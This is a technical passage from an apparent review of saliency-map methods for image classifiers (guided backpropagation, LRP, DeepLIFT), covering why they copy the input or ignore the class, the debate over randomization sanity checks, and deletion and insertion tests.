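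| Direction | Filter | Top weight | Gradient adds | GBP adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | (0.924, 0.383) | +1 | (0.924, 0.383) | (0.924, 0.383) |
| 67.5° | (0.383, 0.924) | +1 | (0.383, 0.924) | (0.383, 0.924) |
| 292.5° | (0.383, −0.924) | −1 | (−0.383, 0.924) | nothing |
| 337.5° | (0.924, −0.383) | −1 | (−0.924, 0.383) | nothing |
| Sum | | | (0, 2.61) | (1.31, 1.31) |

The gradient is correct. Brightening the first pixel slightly leaves the score unchanged, because the gains and losses cancel, while brightening the second raises it. GBP gives both pixels the same value. Its map is already at 45 degrees to the input, compared with 90 for the gradient, because every filter it adds up has a positive dot product with the input.

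With so few filters, GBP still depends on the class. A class with the opposite top weights would get (1.31, −1.31). If we add a second filter in each direction with the opposite top weight, GBP gives (2.61, 0) for both classes, which points exactly along the input, and the gradient is zero for both. A large random network comes close to this balance, since filters in any given direction have positive top weights about as often as negative ones.

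### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires a large number of filters, which Nie and colleagues estimate grows in proportion to $p/\epsilon^2$, where p is the number of values in a patch and ε is the accepted error. For color patches of 3 by 3 pixels, p is 27, and on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the whole photograph as input, usually 150,528 values, so the same formula gives millions of units.

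Their experiments agree with this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, GBP returned a recognizable tabby, while the gradient and DeconvNet returned noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three returned noise. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. So GBP's clear pictures depend partly on how convolutional networks divide up a photograph.

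The proof also assumes that all patches have about the same length $\lVert y_j \rVert$, which is not true of real photographs. Step 4 divides each patch by its length, so a patch with small values is reproduced as strongly as one with large values. The result should resemble a photograph with its local differences in strength evened out, which is still easy to recognize.

### Max pooling and depth

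Adding a max-pooling layer to the small random network did not affect the GBP and gradient maps but turned DeconvNet's noise into a recognizable picture. An inactive unit outputs 0, so the largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit. DeconvNet sends the signal back to the position of that value, so the signal mostly reaches active filters, as in GBP. Zeiler and Fergus had already observed that the recorded positions of the largest values make a reconstruction resemble a piece of the input, but they took this as a way of showing which parts of the photograph matter.

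The correspondence with GBP is only approximate. In some pooling windows no unit is active, and in others several units are active but pooling keeps only the strongest. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the texture-like artifacts in DeconvNet maps. Their account also fits DeconvNet's failure on Springenberg and colleagues' network, which had no max pooling.

For deeper networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the lowest layer still behaves like independent random numbers with mean 0, as the top weights do in the small network. They assume wide layers and make some approximations, but their predictions held in a VGG-16 with random weights, where GBP and DeconvNet reconstructed the photograph's fine detail and the gradient gave noise.

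### What training changes

The theorem doesn't apply to trained networks, because training gives the filters preferred directions. Nie and colleagues offer a less formal argument for these networks. Trained filters cover only some of the directions a patch can have, so some patches excite no filter. For example, most filters in the lowest layer respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky probably activates few of them. Higher layers filter out more patches. GBP sends signals back only along active paths, so the map is a partial copy of the photograph, missing the patches that were filtered out.

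To explain why the partial copy is the same for every class, they compared the weights of neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Any two neurons had very similar histograms of weights, so they inferred that signals sent back from any two neurons would produce almost the same picture. If so, adding up the pictures with non-negative weights gives that same picture, whatever the class. The inference from histograms is weak because two neurons can have the same weights in a different order and respond to different things.

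Their experiments on partly trained networks are better evidence. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the GBP map. Once they reached the last group of convolutional layers, the map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers above had trained or random weights. They also randomized single layers of the trained network. Randomizing the lowest layer blurred the map, randomizing one in the middle left it clean but with much of the background, and randomizing one near the top of the convolutional part left it clean and without the background. These results agree with Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 correction that GBP is insensitive only to the higher layers.

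Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the GBP and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. Some of the gradient's change may be unrelated to the new label, since Smilkov and colleagues had found that the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical photographs with the same label. But GBP's map for "busby" was still a clean picture of a panda, which can't explain why the network answered "busby".

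### Recovering an image and detecting edges

Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces a copy of the image in networks with random weights, and something closer to an edge drawing in trained ones. A copy shows a gray wall as gray, while an edge drawing shows only its outline. Adebayo and colleagues show how a network can produce edges without any training.

They analyze a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a gray picture, applies a ReLU, and adds up all the responses. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it isn't. The gradient at a pixel is then

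$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The filter weights w are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, the nine units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. The value can change only where the pattern of active units changes, which is typically at an edge.

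One row of pixels is enough to show this. Let each unit compute 2 times its left neighbor, plus its own pixel, minus 2 times its right neighbor, and let the row continue with the same values at both ends:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Unit active | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

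The dark half and the bright half both have a gradient of 1, although their pixel values differ by a factor of 20. Only the pixels near the step stand out, whereas a copy of the row would show a dark half and a bright half.

GBP gives the same result as the gradient here. The network adds up the responses, so all the signals from above are positive and GBP has no negative ones to delete. The edges in this example therefore come from the shared filter and the ReLU, not from GBP's rule. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

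Training also shifts GBP from copying the image toward drawing its edges, but through a different mechanism. Suppose training has left only the edge filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for a two-pixel patch. The patch (200, 10) activates (1, −1), and GBP returns that filter, which shows the step between the pixels but not their brightness. The uniform patch (100, 100) gives both filters a response of 0, so GBP returns nothing. With filters in every direction, GBP would have returned an approximate copy of either patch.

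The two descriptions of GBP are not quite complete for a trained network. Nie and colleagues compared GBP maps with the output of a simple detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from it. The pictures looked very similar at first glance, but the detector marked every change in brightness, while GBP left out some of the background. That omission depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, so a GBP map contains some information about training.

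### Chains of non-negative numbers

Other methods besides GBP also lose track of the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) examined a larger group of methods in *When Explanations Lie* and found a different cause for several of them. Excitation Backprop, deep Taylor decomposition (closely related to LRP) and a common version of LRP all divide a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions only. The table of shares between two layers therefore contains no negative numbers. Passing relevance down through the network multiplies many such tables together.

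Take two units per layer. The upper left unit sends 0.6 of its relevance to the lower left unit and 0.4 to the lower right one, and the upper right unit sends 0.3 and 0.7. As a table, the rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Let the same shares hold in every layer, and explain two classes, "cat", whose relevance starts at the left unit, and "dog", whose relevance starts at the right one:

| Layers passed | "Cat" relevance | "Dog" relevance | Gap |
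|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.4300, 0.5700) | (0.4275, 0.5725) | 0.0024 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two classes to 0.3 of its previous size, because it mixes the two units' relevance and never subtracts. After five layers, the two maps are practically identical.

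Sixt and colleagues prove the general statement. The product of a long sequence of non-negative tables approaches a table of rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a table turns every starting signal into a multiple of a single vector c:

$$C = c\,\gamma^{T}, \qquad C v = c\,(\gamma^{T} v)$$

The class, represented by v, affects only the number $\gamma^{T} v$, which can flip the map's sign or change its overall strength. The display rescales the strength anyway. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. For example, two units that share no inputs never mix.

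A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only locally, so convergence over the whole image is slower. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of roughly VGG-16's sizes, the columns became indistinguishable at machine precision after seven multiplications.

Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on real networks. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated each back to the input by the method's own rules, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, almost all the modified backpropagation methods, including GBP, reached at least 0.99. This is more direct evidence of GBP's insensitivity than the similar histograms of weights.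 The theorem doesn't cover GBP, because its backward ReLU makes the pass more than a product of matrices.

They also compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class on 200 photographs. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, LRP's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same, although the photograph contained both animals.

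### Negative signals and attempted repairs

The theory suggests that a method needs negative signals to distinguish between classes, and DeepLIFT provides a good test of this. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on a photograph with its activity on a reference image, such as a blurred copy. It passes positive and negative contributions back through the network separately but lets each affect the other. It was the only modified backpropagation method in the study that did not converge. When Sixt and colleagues removed the interaction between positive and negative contributions, DeepLIFT converged too.

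Several researchers had tried to repair this weakness. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which did much better in the pointing game, subtracts the evidence against a class in the top layer. Sixt and colleagues accept that this makes the map more sensitive to the class, but the layers below still mix everything, so the sensitivity would disappear again with more fully connected layers. Another repair uses an LRP rule that keeps negative values in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. With this combination, randomizing the weights of VGG-16 changed the map, but mainly by making some regions brighter and others darker. The detail within each region stayed the same, much as in Guided Grad-CAM.

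Giving negative contributions more weight in LRP's rule also partly prevented convergence on VGG-16, but it made the maps noisier. A developer who judged by appearance would therefore have moved back toward the settings that ignore the class. Sixt and colleagues mention two further reasons why few people noticed the problem. It is easy to blame the network for an odd map, and the usual test datasets show one kind of object per photograph, so the map has no other object to mark by mistake.

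### Do the maps still carry information?

Zheng and colleagues explain GBP and the non-negative methods with one theory. GBP deletes negative backward signals, the common version of LRP and deep Taylor decomposition delete negative weights, and RectGrad, a method related to GBP, deletes signals that contribute little. In each case, what remains matches the layer's activity more closely than the full gradient does. They call the result alignment with the input and measure it as the cosine similarity between the map and the photograph.

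They prove a version of the image-recovery theorem for all these methods. It requires only that the weights favor no direction, so they need not follow a bell curve. They also prove that if the filters have equal lengths and lie at right angles to each other, a signal that matches a middle layer's activity produces a map below it that aligns better with the input than a random signal's map would. Alignment at one layer thus helps alignment at the next. In the eight-filter example, weighting each active filter by its own response gives (2, 0), which points exactly along the input.

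On VGG-16, alignment rose as Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones. Weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which favor no direction, aligned as well as Gaussian weights, while weights drawn uniformly from a square did significantly worse. Zheng and colleagues present the ring result as a failed prediction of the older theory. But the theorem of Nie and colleagues shows only that Gaussian weights are sufficient, so it doesn't rule out other distributions working as well.

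Their theory leads them to a more favorable view of the maps than earlier critics held. They argue that the maps show the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than importance scores. Randomizing the top layers does not change the maps because random weights preserve alignment. To show that the maps can respond to the top layers, they instead deleted most of the weights, for example keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and much of the maps' content disappeared.

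This explains the randomization results but does not make them less serious, because the maps are also insensitive to differences between the upper layers of two working networks.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the claim by feeding GBP maps back into the network as if they were photographs. They compared the contributions of the last layer's features to the class score for the photograph, c, with those for the map, c*:

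$$S = 1 - \frac{\lVert c^{*} - c \rVert_1}{\lVert c \rVert_1}$$

If two features contribute 3 and 1 for the photograph and 2 and 1 for the map, S is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If they instead contribute −1 and 2 for the map, S is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25. On a ResNet-18 with 92.47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the scores formed one group above zero, where correct answers were more common, and one below, where errors were more common.

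The score may be useful for predicting errors, but it doesn't show that the map isolates what the decision used. An exact copy of the photograph would get the maximum score of 1 and explain nothing, and according to the theory, these methods tend toward a copy. Zheng and colleagues compared their score with two versions of a test that removes low-scoring pixels, but not with an edge drawing or a copy. The score may predict errors simply because clear, typical photographs lose less than unclear ones when turned into a GBP map, and the network is also more likely to get the clear ones right.

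They find further support in backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the picture. GBP's maps highlighted the triggers of four such attacks, which is evidence that the maps contain information the network used. But a method that copies much of the picture will usually include the trigger, and a viewer who didn't know about the attack would still have to pick it out from everything else on the map.

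The claim holds in a limited sense. A trained network's GBP map shows what passed through the convolutional layers, and most of the background missing from the map was filtered out. But the map doesn't show how the scores for "cat" and "dog" use the remaining material differently. It can even suggest the wrong feature. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks labeled a cat's shape filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Such networks rely more on texture than outline, but GBP maps mainly show outlines.

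Zheng and colleagues also propose using the method to track what information survives from layer to layer, which suits it better. In their example, a network had labeled a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a tub. Their maps for successive layers showed the color and background fading while a drain and a human figure came to dominate. They interpret the drain as the cause of the wrong answer, but confirming this would require removing the drain and seeing whether the answer changes.

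## Later criticism and revision of the randomization tests

Critics disputed the randomization tests even before the NeurIPS paper appeared. Most accept that an explanation should change when the network does, but they object to how the tests scale the maps and measure similarity, to the choice of tasks and layers, and to the use of the results to grade saliency methods.

### Signs, black pixels and scaling

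Adebayo and colleagues presented early results at a workshop in 2018. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped invent integrated gradients, replied within months in *A Note About* (2018). They defended only that method, using only MNIST digits.

Their argument starts from the black pixels, which always get a score of zero from integrated gradients with a black baseline. Two maps of the same digit therefore share many zeros. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is about

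$$\rho \approx \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

because the shared zeros rank below everything else in both maps. For p = 0.5 this gives 0.86, and for p = 0.8 it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly measured more than 0.8 for random numbers with half of them zero, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST picture is black. The correlation of almost 1 between trained and random networks was therefore bound to appear once the experimenters took absolute values.

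When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then stayed at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the input image, because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values. Multiplying the same digits by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs and counted all pixels, the correlation fell to 0. In the signed maps, parts of an 8 flipped from supporting the class to opposing it.

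This argument explains the number better than it answers the worry about viewers, because a map of absolute values still shows them the digit. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that viewers might misread such maps and that the display needed more work. They also said they had shown only that the experiment didn't prove the methods untrustworthy, not that the methods were trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues' final paper included signed correlations, which settled much of the dispute about integrated gradients. The argument doesn't apply to guided backpropagation (GBP), which doesn't multiply by the input, so black pixels don't force its values to zero.

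Scaling the maps can also affect the test score. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out that the original test scaled each map by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily from method to method. Suppose a map has 50,000 values between 0 and 4, with an average square of 1. If the largest value rises to 40, scaling by the extremes makes all the other values ten times smaller than before. Dividing by the square root of the average square, a remedy they credit to earlier critics, changes the other values by less than 2 percent.

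Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the randomization tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. In their experiments, guided backpropagation (GBP) still performed poorly compared with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so the scaling used in the original tests doesn't explain its failure.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the maps of a random network and a trained network can agree even if the saliency method is faithful. In an MNIST picture, the digit is the only thing to mark. A random network's map may show the digit because its filters respond to it, and a trained network's map may show it because that is the correct explanation. Yona and Greenfeld added that ImageNet has a similar problem, since many of its photographs show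 one centered object.

They describe the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both things an experiment compares. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which pictures the experimenters use. To remove its influence, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here x is a picture, $M_t$ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and S is the saliency map. The last factor is the probability of the task given the picture. If Λ is not zero, the choice of network affects the map.

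Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right answer depends on something other than the most obvious object, and compared GBP with the gradient map:

- They cut off the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete. GBP's map of a complete digit now differed clearly between the trained and the random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and left others alone. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with a test accuracy of 0.99. Both saliency methods marked the object that mattered for the network in question.
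- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and labeled the pair by the espresso. After further training on such pairs, a ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of about 0.77. Both methods marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photographs for a random ResNet-18 and for one without the further training.

The espresso result is the most useful. It shows that a GBP map can respond to what a network has learned.

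But the modified test is very easy to pass. If GBP's map doesn't change for ordinary digits but changes for the half-digit task, the average is still not zero. A method therefore fails only if its maps don't depend on the network for essentially every task, or if the differences happen to cancel. Yona and Greenfeld admit that this condition may be too weak to separate methods. Evidence from a baboon-and-espresso task also can't show an engineer that a method works on an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

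Yona and Greenfeld's experiments also changed more than the upper layers. They compared whole trained networks with whole random ones, or a network before and after further training, and the paper doesn't report a separate test of the top layers. Training the convolutional layers can remove background from GBP's maps, so these results don't contradict the narrower finding that GBP ignores the layers above. A harder test would use one network with two outputs, one for the digit and one for the shape, and check whether GBP marks different objects for each, but Yona and Greenfeld trained two networks. They also presented the maps as examples, without similarity scores.

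In 2021, Kokhlikyan and colleagues reported a related result for image and text classification. According to Binder and colleagues, they found that the same method could perform very differently when the network and the task changed. This weakens any verdict, even a favorable one, based on one network and one dataset.

### Why noise scores well

Binder and colleagues began by showing that two kinds of test contradict each other. They ran the randomization test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and an occlusion test on the intact networks. The occlusion test blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, GBP and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly in the randomization test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion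 test. Most of the team had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check the reasons they give.

One reason lies in the formula for structural similarity (SSIM). For each pair of patches, it multiplies a factor for their average levels by a factor for their patterns. The pattern factor is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C}$$

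Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.03, the factor is 0.75. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is 0.01. A low score counts as good in this test, so a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score.

The gradient of a deep ReLU network varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it statistically resembles noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test's score can't separate the effect of randomizing the network from the noise already in the method. The same applies to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

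This objection undermines passing results much more than failing ones. Noise can make two maps look unrelated but can't make them look alike, so it doesn't explain why GBP's maps remain so similar after randomization.

### What randomizing the top layers leaves in place

Binder and colleagues' other reason concerns the network itself. In a cascade from the top, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test, and a faithful map should reflect that. The mechanism works as follows:

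1. The intact lower layers turn the photograph into the same feature maps as before. Say that a hat in the picture produces a response of 10 and the surface of a lake a response of 2.
2. The next layer now multiplies these responses by random weights from a bell curve centered on 0. The contributions are 10 times one random number and 2 times another. When the hat's contribution is positive, the lake's exceeds it in only about 6 percent of draws.
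3. Many saliency methods, including gradient times input and some forms of LRP, give the larger of two positive contributions to a unit at least as large a score.
4. The hat therefore tends to stay bright and the lake dark, although the class score has become meaningless.

A stricter version applies to pixels that the lower layers ignore completely. If nothing in the intact layers responds to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map must therefore leave that patch dark both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

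Binder and colleagues tested the idea by keeping VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and replacing the later weights with five different sets of random numbers. LRP's maps still marked the hat, the outline of a fish and a flagstick, and still ignored the lake and the grass. A map of what activated layer 12, computed without the later layers, showed much the same pattern.

Some networks preserve even more. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. One can write such a network approximately as

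$$\hat{f}(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ are the randomized weights and B is the part that travels around them. A faithful map of B should not change. A method could score better in that test only by adding noise or by leaving out part of the explanation.

This is a sound reason not to demand a completely different map, but it only partly explains the GBP result. In the skip-connection case, the network's answers barely changed, while a cascade through the top layers destroys a network's ability to classify. In step 2, the weight on the hat is as likely to be negative as positive, so the hat should count against the class about half the time. A signed map can show that change of sign, but GBP deletes the negative signals that would carry it. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the problem is worst for absolute scores.

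Preserved activations also can't excuse GBP's insensitivity to the class, which appears in trained networks that nobody has randomized.

The occlusion scores also contradict the randomization tests less than they seem to. An occlusion test that follows one class score per photograph doesn't penalize a map that would look the same for every other class. Zheng and colleagues likewise attribute the good occlusion scores of GBP and LRP to their alignment with the input. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, since blurring produces unnatural pictures and the result depends on how the hidden area is filled. They reasonably argue, however, that occlusion examines a trained network that someone might use, whereas a half-randomized network has no practical use.

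### Revised tests

Hedström and colleagues still randomized the network but changed how to score the result. They recommend starting at the lowest layer instead of the highest, or looking only at the fully randomized network, so that the trained features don't survive. They also proposed two new versions of the test, first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps from many noisy copies of the photograph, separately for the trained and the randomized network, and then comparing the two averages. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, since using more, up to 300, changed the results little. On ImageNet photographs, the gradient and SmoothGrad scored worse than before, because averaging removed the noise that had made their maps look different. The scores of GBP and of an LRP version that uses only positive contributions hardly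 changed. The largest difference between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Noise did make the gradient methods look better than they were, as Binder and colleagues had argued, but averaging to reduce it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Either averaging removes only part of the noise, or most of the gap has another cause.

The efficient version doesn't compare two maps at all. It sorts each map's scores into B bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins:

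$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin i, e is the map from the trained network, and ê is the map from the fully randomized one. If 70 percent of the trained network's scores fall in one of four bins and 10 percent in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If the random network's scores spread evenly, it is 1.39, and q is 0.47. A positive q is treated as a good result, on the reasoning that a network with no learned information should produce a less structured map.

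This closes the loophole for methods that always return noise, because their maps have the same entropy for both networks and get a q near 0. But entropy ignores where the scores are. If a map highlights a boat's hull for the trained network and the water for the random one, with the same number of pixels at each brightness, q is 0 even though the explanation has changed completely.

It also randomizes every layer at once, so it can't show that a method ignores only the upper layers, which is GBP's particular weakness. GBP might even score well, because its map for a random network is a near copy of the photograph, which usually has more gray levels than its edge-like map for a trained one.

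Hedström and colleagues scored ten methods with the efficient version of the test, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best on all four tasks, and none of the maps became fully random. They concluded that all ten methods underperformed in absolute terms.

Later work has adopted the efficient version, partly because it needs less computing. *REPEAT* (2024) applies it to estimates of how uncertain a saliency map is, a use its designers didn't have in mind. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, pairs it with the Random Logit test, which compares the map for the target class with the map for another class. The combination is useful because Random Logit checks class sensitivity directly, without changing the trained network. However, the comparison uses SSIM,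 which again gives noisy maps an advantage.

### A yes-or-no test instead of a ranking

Binder and colleagues say their results don't contradict the basic claim that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They want researchers to use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank methods that pass. Their preprint warned that people "often" overestimated the test. The abstract of the conference version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* makes the more defensible claim that the test "can be overinterpreted".

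The case against using GBP to examine what the upper layers have learned still stands despite these criticisms. It held after a change of scaling, denoising barely changed GBP's scores, and the evidence from class comparisons and mathematics doesn't rely on similarity between trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks show that GBP responds to training somewhere in the network, but this is a weaker property than showing how the network chose its answer.

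Similarity scores are not a sound basis for ranking saliency methods. If one method scores 0.2 and another 0.3, the difference may come from noise, the choice of layer order, or features that a faithful map ought to keep. Yet *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, averages the rank correlation over all layers and treats the average as a measure of quality. With four layers, correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as four correlations of 0.5, though the first set could come from a method that ignores half the network.

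There is no agreed threshold for how much a map must change to pass a yes-or-no randomization test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the maps before and after shuffling the weights of one layer alone, so the map hardly changed. Most of its other correlations were low, and the paper concludes that the maps depend strongly on the model. That may be right overall, but the map could reflect almost nothing about that layer.

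### The check as an entry requirement

By 2019, researchers were citing the randomization test in support of new methods. Wang and colleagues state in the abstract of the Score-CAM paper that their method "passes the sanity check". Their section on the test opens by citing Adebayo and colleagues' warning that relying on visual assessment alone can mislead, but the evidence they present is a figure, with no similarity score. It shows maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM before and after they randomized layers from the top. They conclude that all three methods pass and that Score-CAM's maps can therefore reflect the quality of the model.

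Method papers now often include these tests. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) has a section on both the weight and label randomization tests, and *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its method "successfully passes" both kinds of weight randomization. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the randomization test as a standard measure of fidelity.

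The habit has also spread to papers that only use a saliency method. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognize hand signs and wanted to know whether it relied on the hand or the background. They computed Grad-CAM maps, randomized the last convolutional stage and the layers that compute the class scores, and found that the maps became nearly uniform. They took this as confirmation that the maps depend on the learned weights and not on edges in the photograph. They also ran tests that remove and restore pixels, so their argument doesn't depend on the figure.

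Judging maps by eye is less of a problem for Ahmed and Syfullah than it was for Springenberg and colleagues in 2014. Springenberg and colleagues judged whether a map looked good, and a map can look good because of the photograph alone. Ahmed and Syfullah checked whether a map changed after they altered the network, and a change from a sharp spot to a uniform field is easy to see. An edge detector would fail their check because its output does not depend on the network.

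Authors repeat the old mistake when they treat the change as evidence that the original map was right. Ahmed and Syfullah's maps are weighted sums of the feature maps from the stage they randomized. An unweighted sum, which ignores the class, would probably have changed visibly too. Randomizing only the layers above that stage would be more informative, because the feature maps would stay the same and any change would come from how the network uses them. Printing the unweighted sum beside the Grad-CAM map would show how much of the visible change also occurs without class information.

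## Experiments that test which pixels the model uses

A saliency map can pass a randomization test because it depends on the network's weights, yet still mark pixels that don't affect the network's answer. To check whether the marked pixels matter, some experiments remove or restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and record the network's response. In others, researchers construct the images and train the network so that they know beforehand which region it uses.

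### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, one replaces the highest-ranked pixel with a neutral value such as black, then the next highest, and so on until nothing of the photograph is left. After each step, one records the probability that the network gives to the class. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as averages along the curves:

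$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t\big(I^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big)$$

N is the number of pixels, and $f_t$ is the model's probability for class t. $I^{(k)}_{\text{del}}$ is the original image without the k pixels that the saliency map ranks highest, and $I^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}$ contains only those pixels. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

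Suppose a photograph has four regions, and the network gives "boat" a probability of 0.9. If removing the regions one at a time in one map's order lowers this to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion score is the average of those four values, 0.1. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.4, so the first map ranked the important region higher.

Neither score uses hand-drawn boxes, so if the network recognizes boats by the water, a map that highlights the water scores well. The scores also depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so they don't change if you take the square root of every positive value, even though this can enlarge a box drawn from the map.

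### Pictures unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and a network can respond to it erratically. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a digit classifier that was 91 percent confident in its prediction for an image of pure noise. When the probability of "boat" falls as pixels are deleted, either those pixels were evidence for "boat" or the image has become too unlike the training data.

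In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much a network's accuracy drops because altered images look unlike the ones it was trained on. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

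Qiu and colleagues propose multiplying each probability by an "inlier score", an estimate of how likely the altered picture is to belong to the original data. A probability of 0.9 with an inlier score of 0.2 counts as 0.18. The correction helps only to the extent that the estimate is accurate, and the estimate comes from another trained model.

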